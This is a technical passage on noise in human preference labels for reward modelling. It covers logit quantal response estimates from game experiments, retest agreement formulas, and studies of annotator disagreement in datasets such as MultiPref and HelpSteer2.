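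The third block separates the two models better. Given what the other side did, Row faced a gap of 0.14 cents and chose the worse action 39% of the time, while Column faced a gap of 0.25 cents and did so 30% of the time. The player with the larger gap made fewer errors, as the logit rule implies. In the first block, however, Row erred 47% of the time at a gap of 0.23 cents, and Column erred 37% of the time at a gap of 0.06 cents. Early on, subjects may not have known how often their opponents chose each action, so the gap they perceived could have differed from the calculated one.

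In the last four plays, both sides chose the less profitable action more than half the time, and Turocy's two methods of estimating λ give opposite results. The first method finds the equilibrium closest to the data and gives an effectively infinite λ, which means Nash play. The second method measures how well each player responded to the opponents' observed choices and gives a λ of 0. The two estimates also differ in the first block of plays, at 1.85 and 1.01, but nearly agree in the second and third blocks. The second method is closer to the analysis of preference labels, since labeling involves no opponent. Turocy matched McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of λ but could not reproduce their log-likelihood, so comparisons of fit that use it need some caution.

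### Whether λ carries over

The rise in λ between the second and third blocks might reflect learning, but the trend doesn't continue in the final plays. Estimates of λ can also vary a lot by chance. Turocy simulated 100 datasets of 50 plays each from the Ochs game with λ fixed at 1.5. The equilibrium method was right on average, but its estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. Estimates for individual annotators with only a few dozen labels could be similarly unreliable.

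McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of λ also differ between games. With payoffs measured in 1982 cents, Turocy gives their estimates as about 1.3 for a four-action game from Barry O'Neill and about 0.25 for a five-action game from Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. If two actions differed in expected payoff by one cent, people would pick the better one 79% of the time at the first value and 56% at the second. At the first-block value from the Ochs game, they would pick it 86% of the time.

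If λ is a fixed trait, behaviour should also change when an experimenter multiplies all the payoffs, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling λ. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this prediction for logit equilibrium and found little support. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better.

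One possible explanation is that people judge a difference in payoffs relative to the payoffs on offer. Luce's power form has this property, since multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. Matching pennies experiments provide some evidence for this explanation. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated λ at 7.5 and noted that an earlier experiment with different payoffs had given 6.7. But rescaling McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates by the range of payoffs in each game gives about 2.1 for Ochs's first block, 12 for O'Neill and 2.9 for Rapoport and Boebel, which still differ by a factor of almost six.

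A λ measured on one labelling task is unreliable for another until someone checks it there. Even the mix of responses in a dataset could affect λ. If annotators judge gaps relative to the range of quality they see, adding some terrible responses would make their choices between good ones less consistent.

### Tests that leave the curve open

People may respond quantally without following the logit curve, so *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, by Emerson Melo, Kirill Pogorelskiy and Matthew Shum, tests QRE without assuming a particular curve. Because unrestricted QRE can match any behaviour in a single game, the test compares several games and assumes that the disturbances have the same distribution in each.

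With two actions, the test requires that players never choose an action less often when its payoff advantage rises. With three or more, Melo and colleagues use the cyclic monotonicity inequalities. For a pair of games, the analyst multiplies the change in each action's expected payoff by the change in its choice probability, and the sum of these products must not be negative. If one action's expected payoff rises by 10 points while the others stay the same, and players choose that action 5 percentage points less often, the sum is −0.5, which violates the condition. Longer cycles of games give further inequalities.

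The experiment used 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, and four card-matching games with three actions each. Each subject played 40 rounds against randomly changing opponents and took both roles at different times. Only Row's payoffs differed between games. In one game, Row earned 55 points instead of 30 when both players chose the joker. The Nash prediction is still that Row chooses each card one third of the time, but subjects in that role chose the joker 44% of the time, compared with 38% in the base game.

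Melo and colleagues rejected QRE for the pooled data, for which the 2016 preprint reports a test statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. All of the violations came from Row choices, and allowing for risk aversion did not change these results. They then tested each subject separately, using the subject's own play in the opposite role as a stand-in for what that subject expected of opponents, and rejected quantal response for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level and 37 at the 10% level. When they used the actual choices of each subject's opponents instead, they rejected it at the 5% level for 7 subjects as Row and 16 as Column.

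The individual results are weaker evidence for quantal response than they may appear. In simulations with at least 1,000 rounds, the test always detected behaviour that broke every inequality. But each subject played only 40 rounds, and the test could easily miss a moderate violation in that few.

Hoelzemann and colleagues collected more data per person. Their 100 participants in Vienna each played 200 matching pennies games. In every game, each player had one payoff that could take any of 20 values from 10 to 48, and the others stayed fixed at 8 or 16. They tested quantal response under four sets of assumptions, in which "flexible" means estimated from the choices:

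| Assumptions | Test statistic, pooled data | Participants for whom the test rejected quantal response |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equals money, logit errors | 246 | 70% |
| Flexible utility, logit errors | 182 | about 50% |
| Utility equals money, flexible errors | 95 | about 50% |
| Both flexible | 94 | 30% |

The pooled statistic would need to be below 12.6 to pass at the 5% level, so QRE fails in every row. It was still a good approximation. With flexible errors, the model achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing and gave the best predictions for participants left out of the fit. The 30% in the last row probably overstates the share of people who did not respond quantally, because in simulations with 200 rounds per player, the same test wrongly rejected 8% to 13% of true quantal responders at the 5% level.

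Relaxing the logit assumption improved the pooled fit much more than relaxing the assumption about utility. Compared with a logistic distribution of the same variance, the estimated errors included more small ones and more very large ones, with fewer in between. Pooling people with different values of λ produces this pattern even if each person follows the logit rule. Suppose half the people have λ = 2 and half have λ = 0.5. At a gap of 1, the pool picks the better option 75% of the time. A single logit curve through that point predicts an error rate of 1.2% at a gap of 4, but the pool's error rate is 6%. The problem is common because most experimental work estimates one logit parameter for a whole group of subjects, as Golman (2012) points out in *Homogeneity Bias*.

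The estimated errors also did not average zero. Participants tended to choose the action at the top of the screen as if it paid about €3 (6% of the highest payoff) more than it did. On a logit curve with the λ of 7.5 reported above, this bias would turn an even split into roughly 65/35. A similar preference for whichever response appears first would distort preference labels unless developers randomised the order or modelled the bias.

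Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that even the simplest logit QRE fitted much better than Nash equilibrium, which leaves out the effect of players' own payoffs. They then compared QRE with the level-k model, in which players hold wrong beliefs about their opponents. A level-1 player assumes the opponent chooses at random, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is level 1, and so on. When the researchers simulated 2,000 rounds of play in which both sides reasoned at the same level, their test rejected QRE almost every time.

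### Comparing paths in a driving task

The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) are closer to AI labelling. Participants learned the rules of a computer game in which a vehicle drives across a grid to a destination. Each move on ordinary road loses 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The drive ends when the vehicle reaches the destination or hits a sheep. Participants then saw pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Because the researchers knew the point values, they could calculate the utility gap between the paths under different theories of what makes a path better.

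The usual theory, partial return, adds up the points earned along the path. Its logit version is

P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(return₁ − return₂)

where σ is the logistic function. The regret model instead measures how far each move falls short of the best one available. If V(s) is the most that the vehicle can earn from position s, and Q(s, a) is the most it can earn after making move a there, the regret of that move is V(s) − Q(s, a). Adding this up over the path gives

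P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the destination. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one, for a partial return of −2. Path B goes three moves straight towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. With λ = 1, the partial return model predicts that 73% of people prefer A. But after path A the vehicle still needs 13 moves, so the whole trip takes 16 moves, six more than necessary. Subtracting 1 for the coin gives A a regret of 5. B has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that more than 99% of people prefer B.

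The two models use the same noise rule and the same λ. If people choose by regret but the analyst assumes they choose by partial return, no positive λ can predict the majority for B. On pairs like this one, the best available fit is λ = 0, so the analyst would conclude that annotators choose at random, even though they make fewer than one error in a hundred. A consistent majority against the option with the higher utility under a model therefore suggests that the model has the wrong utility.

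The experiments tried to move participants towards one model or the other. The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy, which is the standard reward-model loss averaged over the labels. They multiplied the true point values by whatever positive constant fitted best, which amounts to estimating λ. They also counted how often a version of each model without noise predicted the label. The comparisons with control groups came out as follows:

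| Change to the labelling task | Target model | Participants, target/control | Labels fitted the target model better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's score on the target measure | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes |
| Showing each path's score on the target measure | Regret | 43/42 | Yes |
| Teaching the target measure | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes |
| Teaching it, then labelling a different game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes |
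| Teaching the target measure | Regret | 10/10 | Yes |
| Teaching it, then labelling a different game | Regret | 10/10 | No clear difference |
| Changing only the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly |
| Changing only the question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, but not significantly |

In the last two rows, control participants answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The new wording changed the labels only slightly, but reward functions learned from the reworded questions' labels led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control labels.

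Labels that agreed better with a preference model did not always improve training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught labelers about partial return and collected labels in the same game, the learned reward functions did worse than those learned from the control group's labels. They attribute this to reward values that partial return labels do not determine.

Labels from the control groups suggest that people lean towards regret without being taught it. In the new game, untrained participants followed the regret model more closely than participants trained on partial return followed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Knox and others also found that regret fitted human labels better than partial return did. This existing tendency may partly explain why teaching regret made no clear difference in the new game. The researchers also suspect fatigue,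 since regret is harder to calculate.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. A bad decision could then turn out well by luck, so the researchers distinguished regret from a third measure, change in expected return, which includes the effect of where the vehicle happens to land. Neither rewording of the question moved labels significantly towards the measure it was meant to encourage. The one meant to encourage change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret.

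The groups were very small in every experiment except the first. Ten people supplied each set of 500 labels in the teaching experiments, and the significance tests compared labels rather than people. One person's labels are likely to resemble each other, so the tests may overstate the significance of the results. Exclusions may also have affected the comparisons. When training and labelling used the same game, the researchers excluded 1 of 11 people taught regret but 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups.

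Throughout, the researchers dropped anyone who ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This is a sensible check on attention, but it removes the people who made errors on the clearest pairs. The remaining labels are therefore little help in choosing between the logit and tremble models, which differ most on those pairs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears for chatbots when annotators judge single responses. It could reappear in longer conversations. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may be the best way to reach a good answer. An annotator who rewards immediate results could therefore rate it lower than one who rewards good decisions, and neither would be making a mistake.

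Participants in Vienna could win the amounts on their screens. The drivers were paid a flat fee, but they knew what a coin or a sheep was worth in points. Annotators have no points table, and usually no money depends on choosing the better answer. If 40% of them choose the answer that a developer considers worse, the developer can't calculate the difference in value between the answers and check whether 40% is more than the model predicts. The experiments support the general idea that people choose better options more often, but they don't supply a value of λ for preference labels or show that the logit curve fits those labels.

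## Repeated judgments by the same annotator

Even without known payoffs, a developer can measure noise by showing an annotator the same pair again a few days later. Both labels come from the same person, so if they differ, the cause can't be a difference in taste between annotators. Repeat labels are therefore the most direct measure of choice noise, the part of a label that could change if the same person judged again.

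The table shows what repeats would reveal about three groups of annotators who all split 60/40 in favour of response A.

| Source of the 60/40 split | Two different annotators agree | An annotator repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better | 52% | 52% |
| 80% click at random, 20% see that A is clearly better | 52% | 60% |
| 60% strongly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | 52% | nearly 100% |

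Agreement between different people is 52% in every row because it depends only on the overall split (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). McFadden's equivalence between one inconsistent person and a crowd of consistent people with different tastes holds only when each person answers once. Repeating the question immediately identifies the group with strong but opposite tastes. Telling the first two groups apart is harder, since it takes about 300 repeats to distinguish 52% agreement from 60%. Asking each person several more times would help, because one fifth of the second group would never change their answer.

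### From agreement to noise

Suppose an annotator chooses A with probability p on each occasion, and the two judgments are independent. The annotator chooses A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so the probability of repeating an answer is

q = p² + (1 − p)²

Expanding this gives 2q − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1 = (2p − 1)². If p stands for the probability of choosing whichever response the annotator favours, so that it is at least one half, then

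p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2

Under the logit rule, the log odds of p equal λ times the utility gap. Repeated labels don't separate λ from the gap any better than single labels do.

| Repeat agreement q | Chance p of choosing the favoured response | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 58% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 68% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 82% | 90% | 2.20 |

Agreement is lower than p in every row because either of the two judgments can go wrong. The conversion is very sensitive at the bottom of the table, where a difference of six percentage points in agreement moves p from 60% to 70%. If agreement is below 50%, the formula has no solution.

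The formula assumes that annotators don't remember their first answers. If they repeat some answers from memory, they look more precise than they are. For example, if p is really 70%, agreement should be 58%. If annotators copy a quarter of their earlier answers from memory, agreement rises to 68.5%, and the formula gives a p of 80%.

An annotator's two judgments may not be independent even if they have forgotten the first one. Someone who misunderstands a technical answer on Monday will probably misunderstand it again on Thursday, and the formula counts the repeated mistake as a preference. Habits also affect the result. An annotator who always picks the response on the left agrees with themselves 100% of the time if the responses stay in place and 0% of the time if they swap sides. If an annotator really changes their mind between sessions, the formula counts the change as noise.

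The last assumption is that p is the same for every pair. When p varies, the formula overstates its average, because agreement depends on the square of 2p − 1, which gives very clear pairs disproportionate weight. If p is 60% on half the pairs and 100% on the rest, the average p is 80%. Average agreement is then 76%, from which the formula gives a p of 86%. The average p always lies between q and the formula's value, and it equals q only if p is either 50% or 100% on every pair. The formula can also understate the average gap, since agreement barely changes once a gap is large. If the clear half had a scaled gap of 6, the average gap would be 3.2, but the formula would give 1.8.

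### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides retest data on pairwise labels. Participants took queries from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

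| First answer | Comparisons | Same response preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% |

An overall agreement of 68% implies that participants chose the response they favoured with probability p = 0.80, which corresponds to a scaled gap of about 1.4. If the 75 comparisons are independent, the 95% interval for agreement is 57% to 77%, which gives a p between 0.68 and 0.87 and a scaled gap between 0.8 and 1.9. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied the repeats. Even if the 68% were exact, the average p could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.80 if p varies between pairs.

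These pairs were also atypical. For each participant, the researchers used a language model to rank 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences caused by the memories. Annotators would probably be less consistent on pairs with smaller differences.

Ties complicate the conversion. All 75 first answers favoured one response, so if participants could answer "about the same" in the second session, each such answer counted as a disagreement. Ties made up 18% of the judgments the researchers kept from the main study. If 12 of the 24 disagreements were ties, people who chose a side both times agreed with themselves 81% of the time. The formula would then give a p of 0.89 and a scaled gap of 2.1, well above the first estimate.

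The 15-point difference in consistency between "much better" and "slightly better" labels may be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.21, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five if both groups were equally consistent. A reliable test would need about 150 repeats in each group. Agreement in the "slightly better" group isn't significantly above the 50% expected from coin-flipping, but that group has only 29 comparisons. The researchers cited that group's low consistency when they restricted their modelling to 291 "much better" labels.

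If the difference is real, it is evidence against a tremble model with one error rate. A 20% tremble rate would also give 68% agreement overall, but agreement would not rise with the gap, whereas under the logit rule it does. A tremble model could still fit if careless participants said "slightly better" more often than careful ones.

A real difference would not show that the "much better" pairs had larger utility gaps, because participants' first answers determined the groups. Suppose every pair has the same scaled gap of 1.39, and the annotator says "much better" whenever the perceived difference, including the random disturbance, exceeds 1.2. The annotator would then say "much better" in 62% of first answers, and would choose the same response again for 73% of those pairs and 60% of the "slightly better" pairs. The study found almost the same numbers. In this example, strong first answers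 are repeated more often because a disturbance rarely makes the worse response look much better. For the same reason, the formula doesn't apply to each group separately.

Repeat agreement is also a poor upper limit on a reward model's accuracy, because a predictor doesn't add a second round of human noise. In the single-gap example, a predictor that always picked the annotator's favoured response would match 89% of "much better" labels, even though the annotator repeats only 73% of them. The study's model correctly predicted 72.8% of "much better" labels from participants it had not trained on, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the 73.9% retest figure.

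### Repeated and similar ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a text-similarity model to find closely matching prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

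These percentages are hard to interpret as noise. For PRISM, the paper's appendix gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. For PluriHarms, the paired prompts were similar, not repeated, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of the seven pairs. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers. By the appendix's definitions, roughly 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction the researchers considered correct.

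The three prompt pairs judged equivalent provide better evidence. Ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these 44 don't show how often people change their scores.

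A score can change while the preference stays the same. If an annotator gives responses A and B scores of 80 and 60 one day, and 60 and 40 a week later, both scores count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but a pairwise label would favour A each time. With a closer pair, a change of a few points could reverse the label without either score counting as inconsistent. The rule therefore doesn't provide a value of q for the repeat-agreement formula.

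The researchers also measured consistency by grouping PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and calculating the variance of each annotator's ratings within each group. They divided this by the variance expected if the same annotator's ratings had been grouped at random, and treated annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. Filtering out the high-ratio annotators changed the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

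The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the pool, although Ghafouri and colleagues also present the figure as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The classification result comes from simulations that drew five annotators at a time and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed classification in simulations with only low-ratio annotators, and 11 changed in simulations with only high-ratio ones.

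Neither result depends on anyone rating the same item twice. If an annotator rates five prompts about self-injury at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, those ratings have a high variance. But if the prompts range from mild to severe, and the annotator would give the same ratings next week, the variance reflects careful judgment rather than noise. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but it doesn't show that the excluded annotators were unreliable.

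People can be fairly consistent when they describe responses instead of choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later repeated some ratings with the order reversed. Of 24 repeats for each question, annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No repeat differed by more than one point, whereas two annotators were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time. The samples are small and the ratings are not preference labels, but most of the variation in this task seems to come from differences between people.

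### Absent preferences and weak ones

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions were almost unrelated to their own answers months earlier. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. With a constructed preference, the person does weigh real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the moment or the wording. One PRISM participant scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suggest that the answer looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

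The researchers concede that random utility models often handle constructed preferences well. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. In a logit model, the scaled utility gap is then 1.1 and repeated judgments should agree 62.5% of the time. But they object that the same model doesn't separate a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from variation driven by features such as wording or presentation order, which a reward model shouldn't learn.

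Repeated judgments of a single pair can't distinguish an annotator who finds the two responses equally good from one who has no opinion. The first has a utility gap of zero and the second can be described as having a λ of zero, so both choose A half the time. Other pairs can help, because the first annotator will choose consistently when one response is clearly better and the second will not.

When annotators have no preference between two responses, the effect on the model depends on how they choose. If they answer at random, their labels waste money and add noise, but with enough labels the fitted score difference still goes to zero. The damage is worse if they fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer response, because their repeat agreement can then be close to 100% and the model learns a large score difference. A retest that swaps the order of the responses or rewords the prompt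 exposes some of these habits, but swapping the order does not expose a preference for length.

Statisticians could add a parameter for each of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should treat the problems differently, excluding or downweighting non-attitudes but responding to constructed preferences by asking better questions. This is a good reason to collect repeats and offer a "no opinion" option, but a weaker reason to give up random utility models. A model could include a separate component for each kind of answer if developers had the data to estimate it. Repeats also don't reveal another problem the researchers raise, which is that annotators may interpret a question differently from the developer. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

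### Checking annotators with repeats

A developer could monitor each annotator by adding repeats to ordinary labelling work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of an annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person. That minimum is enough to identify only very poor annotators. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from 48% to 85%, which is consistent with anything from coin-flipping to a p of 0.92.

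Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this kind of self-consistency monitoring mathematically. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Careful annotators can still give two different labels, with probability δ/2. A careless label agrees with its repeat half the time, so overall agreement is

q = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

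If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, for example, the annotator repeats 90.5% of their answers.

The model assumes that η and δ are the same for every pair, so carelessness does not depend on how close the responses are. It also assumes that the annotator is either careful every time a given pair appears or careless every time. If attention instead lapsed independently on each appearance, η² would replace η in the formula. With δ at zero, 68% agreement would then mean that the annotator was careful 60% of the time instead of 36%.

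Agreement determines only the product η(1 − δ). The same 68% could come from an annotator who pays attention to only 36% of pairs but always judges those the same way (η = 0.36, δ = 0), or from one who reads every pair and has δ = 0.64. The second annotator is the logit chooser with p = 0.8, because two independent quantal choices disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which makes δ equal to 4p(1 − p). A company that assumed careful people rarely change their minds would penalise this annotator for having been given close pairs.

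Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that any method of estimating η from n repeats has a worst-case average error of at least a constant divided by (1 − δ)√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many repeats, as does keeping it unchanged when δ rises from 0 to 0.5. In one of their examples, a company wants annotators to be careful on 95% of pairs and penalises those who are careful on 80% or fewer. If the company knew that δ was 0.1, it would need about 220 repeats per annotator to tell these two levels apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

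The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated from preference probabilities in four datasets that expert checks would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of them, because most pairs in those three were close. Self-consistency monitoring would need fewer pairs for a range of assumed values of δ, especially on the dataset with the closest comparisons.

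That advantage depends on why the pairs were close. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, a careful annotator may disagree with the expert but will repeat their own answer, so repeats are much more informative. If everyone finds the choice difficult, repeats have no such advantage. For a logit chooser, 1 − δ in the agreement formula equals (2p − 1)². If the expert has the same values and precision as the annotator, the quantity that replaces 1 − δ is also (2p − 1)², so repeats and expert labels are equally informative. A label from an expert who made no random errors would be more informative than the annotator's own second label.

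Paying annotators for self-consistency also changes their incentives. In the model, a careless annotator chooses at random, but one who always chose the longer response would earn the full bonus without reading either response.

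## Many annotators judging the same pair

In some datasets, several annotators each label the same pair once, instead of one annotator labeling it several times. If the annotators disagree, the cause can be noise in each person's choice, differences between people, or both.

### Splitting the variance

Score a label as 1 if the annotator chose response A and 0 if they chose response B. Let p_i be the probability that annotator i chooses A, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over all annotators. A label from a randomly drawn annotator then has variance p̄(1 − p̄). Since the average of p_i² equals p̄² plus the variance of p_i,

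p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is choice noise, and the variance of p_i measures how much annotators differ. The table applies the formula to three populations.

| Population | Share choosing A | Noise share of variance | Two different annotators agree | An annotator repeats their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of zero for everyone | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
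| Two equal groups, scaled gaps of +3 and −3 | 50% | 18% | 50% | 91% |
| 80% click at random, 20% always choose A | 60% | 83% | 52% | 60% |

With one vote per person, the populations in the top two rows look identical, however many people vote. In the population with two groups, each annotator picks their favoured response about 95% of the time, so p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.045, which is 18% of the total variance of 0.25.

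Repeated labels from each annotator can separate the two terms. Two labels from annotator i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and labels from two different annotators disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). The noise share is therefore the average disagreement within annotators divided by the disagreement between annotators. For the two opposed groups, that is 9% divided by 50%, or 18%.

Annotators can differ in how carefully they read as well as in taste. In the table's last row, nobody prefers B, but differences between people still account for 17% of the variance because some of them read the responses and others didn't. Carelessness can explain only a limited share of the variance between people. If nobody prefers B, every p_i is at least one half, so p_i(1 − p_i) is at least (1 − p_i)/2. Averaging this and dividing by p̄(1 − p̄) gives a minimum noise share of 1/(2p̄), which is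 83% for a 60/40 split. If noise made up only half the variance of such a split, some annotators would have to prefer B.

### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these splits. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, marking one response as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

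"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

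Noise alone could produce rates like these. If we ignore ties and the filter on slight preferences, four annotators who each chose the better response 88% of the time would disagree on 40% of pairs. Noise can even produce strong preferences on both sides. Suppose all annotators value two responses equally but perceive the difference with logit noise, and report a significant preference whenever the perceived difference exceeds 1.39. Each response then gets a significant preference from 20% of annotators. With four annotators, there is a 31% chance that each response gets at least one.

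Zhang and colleagues therefore examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded another 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
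| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, annotators compared a 356-word response with a 53-word response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Some people want the longer answer and others don't, and neither group has misread anything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

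The coding makes differences in taste plausible but does not measure them. The coders inferred causes from the text, with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They coded only pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and pairs with unanimous labels may differ in length just as often. An annotator with no firm view on length might also choose the long answer one day and the short one the next, which would be choice noise even though length was the reason both times.

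### Reward models on contested pairs

The reward models provide better evidence against a single shared utility. If all annotators had the same utilities and chose by the logit rule with the same precision, they would disagree mainly on close pairs. A good reward model should then give contested pairs small score gaps, similar to the gaps for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models for each dataset from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They used either the majority verdict on each pair or every individual label. They also trained models on HelpSteer2's numerical scores by regression. With each annotator's scores for a response combined, the regression model's average score gaps were:

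- 1.57 on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice;
- 1.22 on diverging pairs;
- 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides;
- 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

The contested pairs look more like agreed pairs than like ties. The gap is also slightly larger when the disagreement is stronger. If annotators shared the same utilities, pairs with strong disagreement would have smaller gaps than average, because a larger true gap makes significant preferences on both sides less likely. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1.39, raising the true gap from 0 to 2 cuts that chance from 31% to 12%.

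Zhang and colleagues next tried to use the score gap to detect significantly contested pairs. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Every reward model with a single score per response had a value between 0.40 and 0.49, including two much larger existing models. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.

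Majority labels inflate the fitted score gap because they hide how close the vote was. If 60% of people prefer A, the correct pooled score gap is 0.41. But A wins the majority vote among five annotators 68% of the time, and the gap fitted to those verdicts is 0.77.

These results count against a model in which one shared score and logit noise of constant precision explain all the labels. Weak reward models could partly explain the results instead, since they matched only 64% to 68% of individual labels. But they gave smaller score gaps to ties than to clear preferences, so they had learned something about how close the responses were. Each annotator may still follow the logit rule with their own utilities. A pooled score can also still help predict the more popular response, even when it indicates little about how divided people are.

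To capture disagreement among annotators, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict both an average score and a spread of scores for each response. Their best versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on the same detection task, with little change in accuracy. Because each annotator judged a pair only once, the spread combines noise in individual judgments with differences in taste between annotators.

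A language model used as a judge had a similar problem. It named a winner about as often in MultiPref's diverging pairs (74%) as in the agreed pairs (73%), and did so in 43% of the ties. When annotators had disagreed over whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge chose the response that answered 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Replacing human annotators with such a judge would record a consistent preference where the annotators were divided.

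### Does a stronger preference predict agreement?

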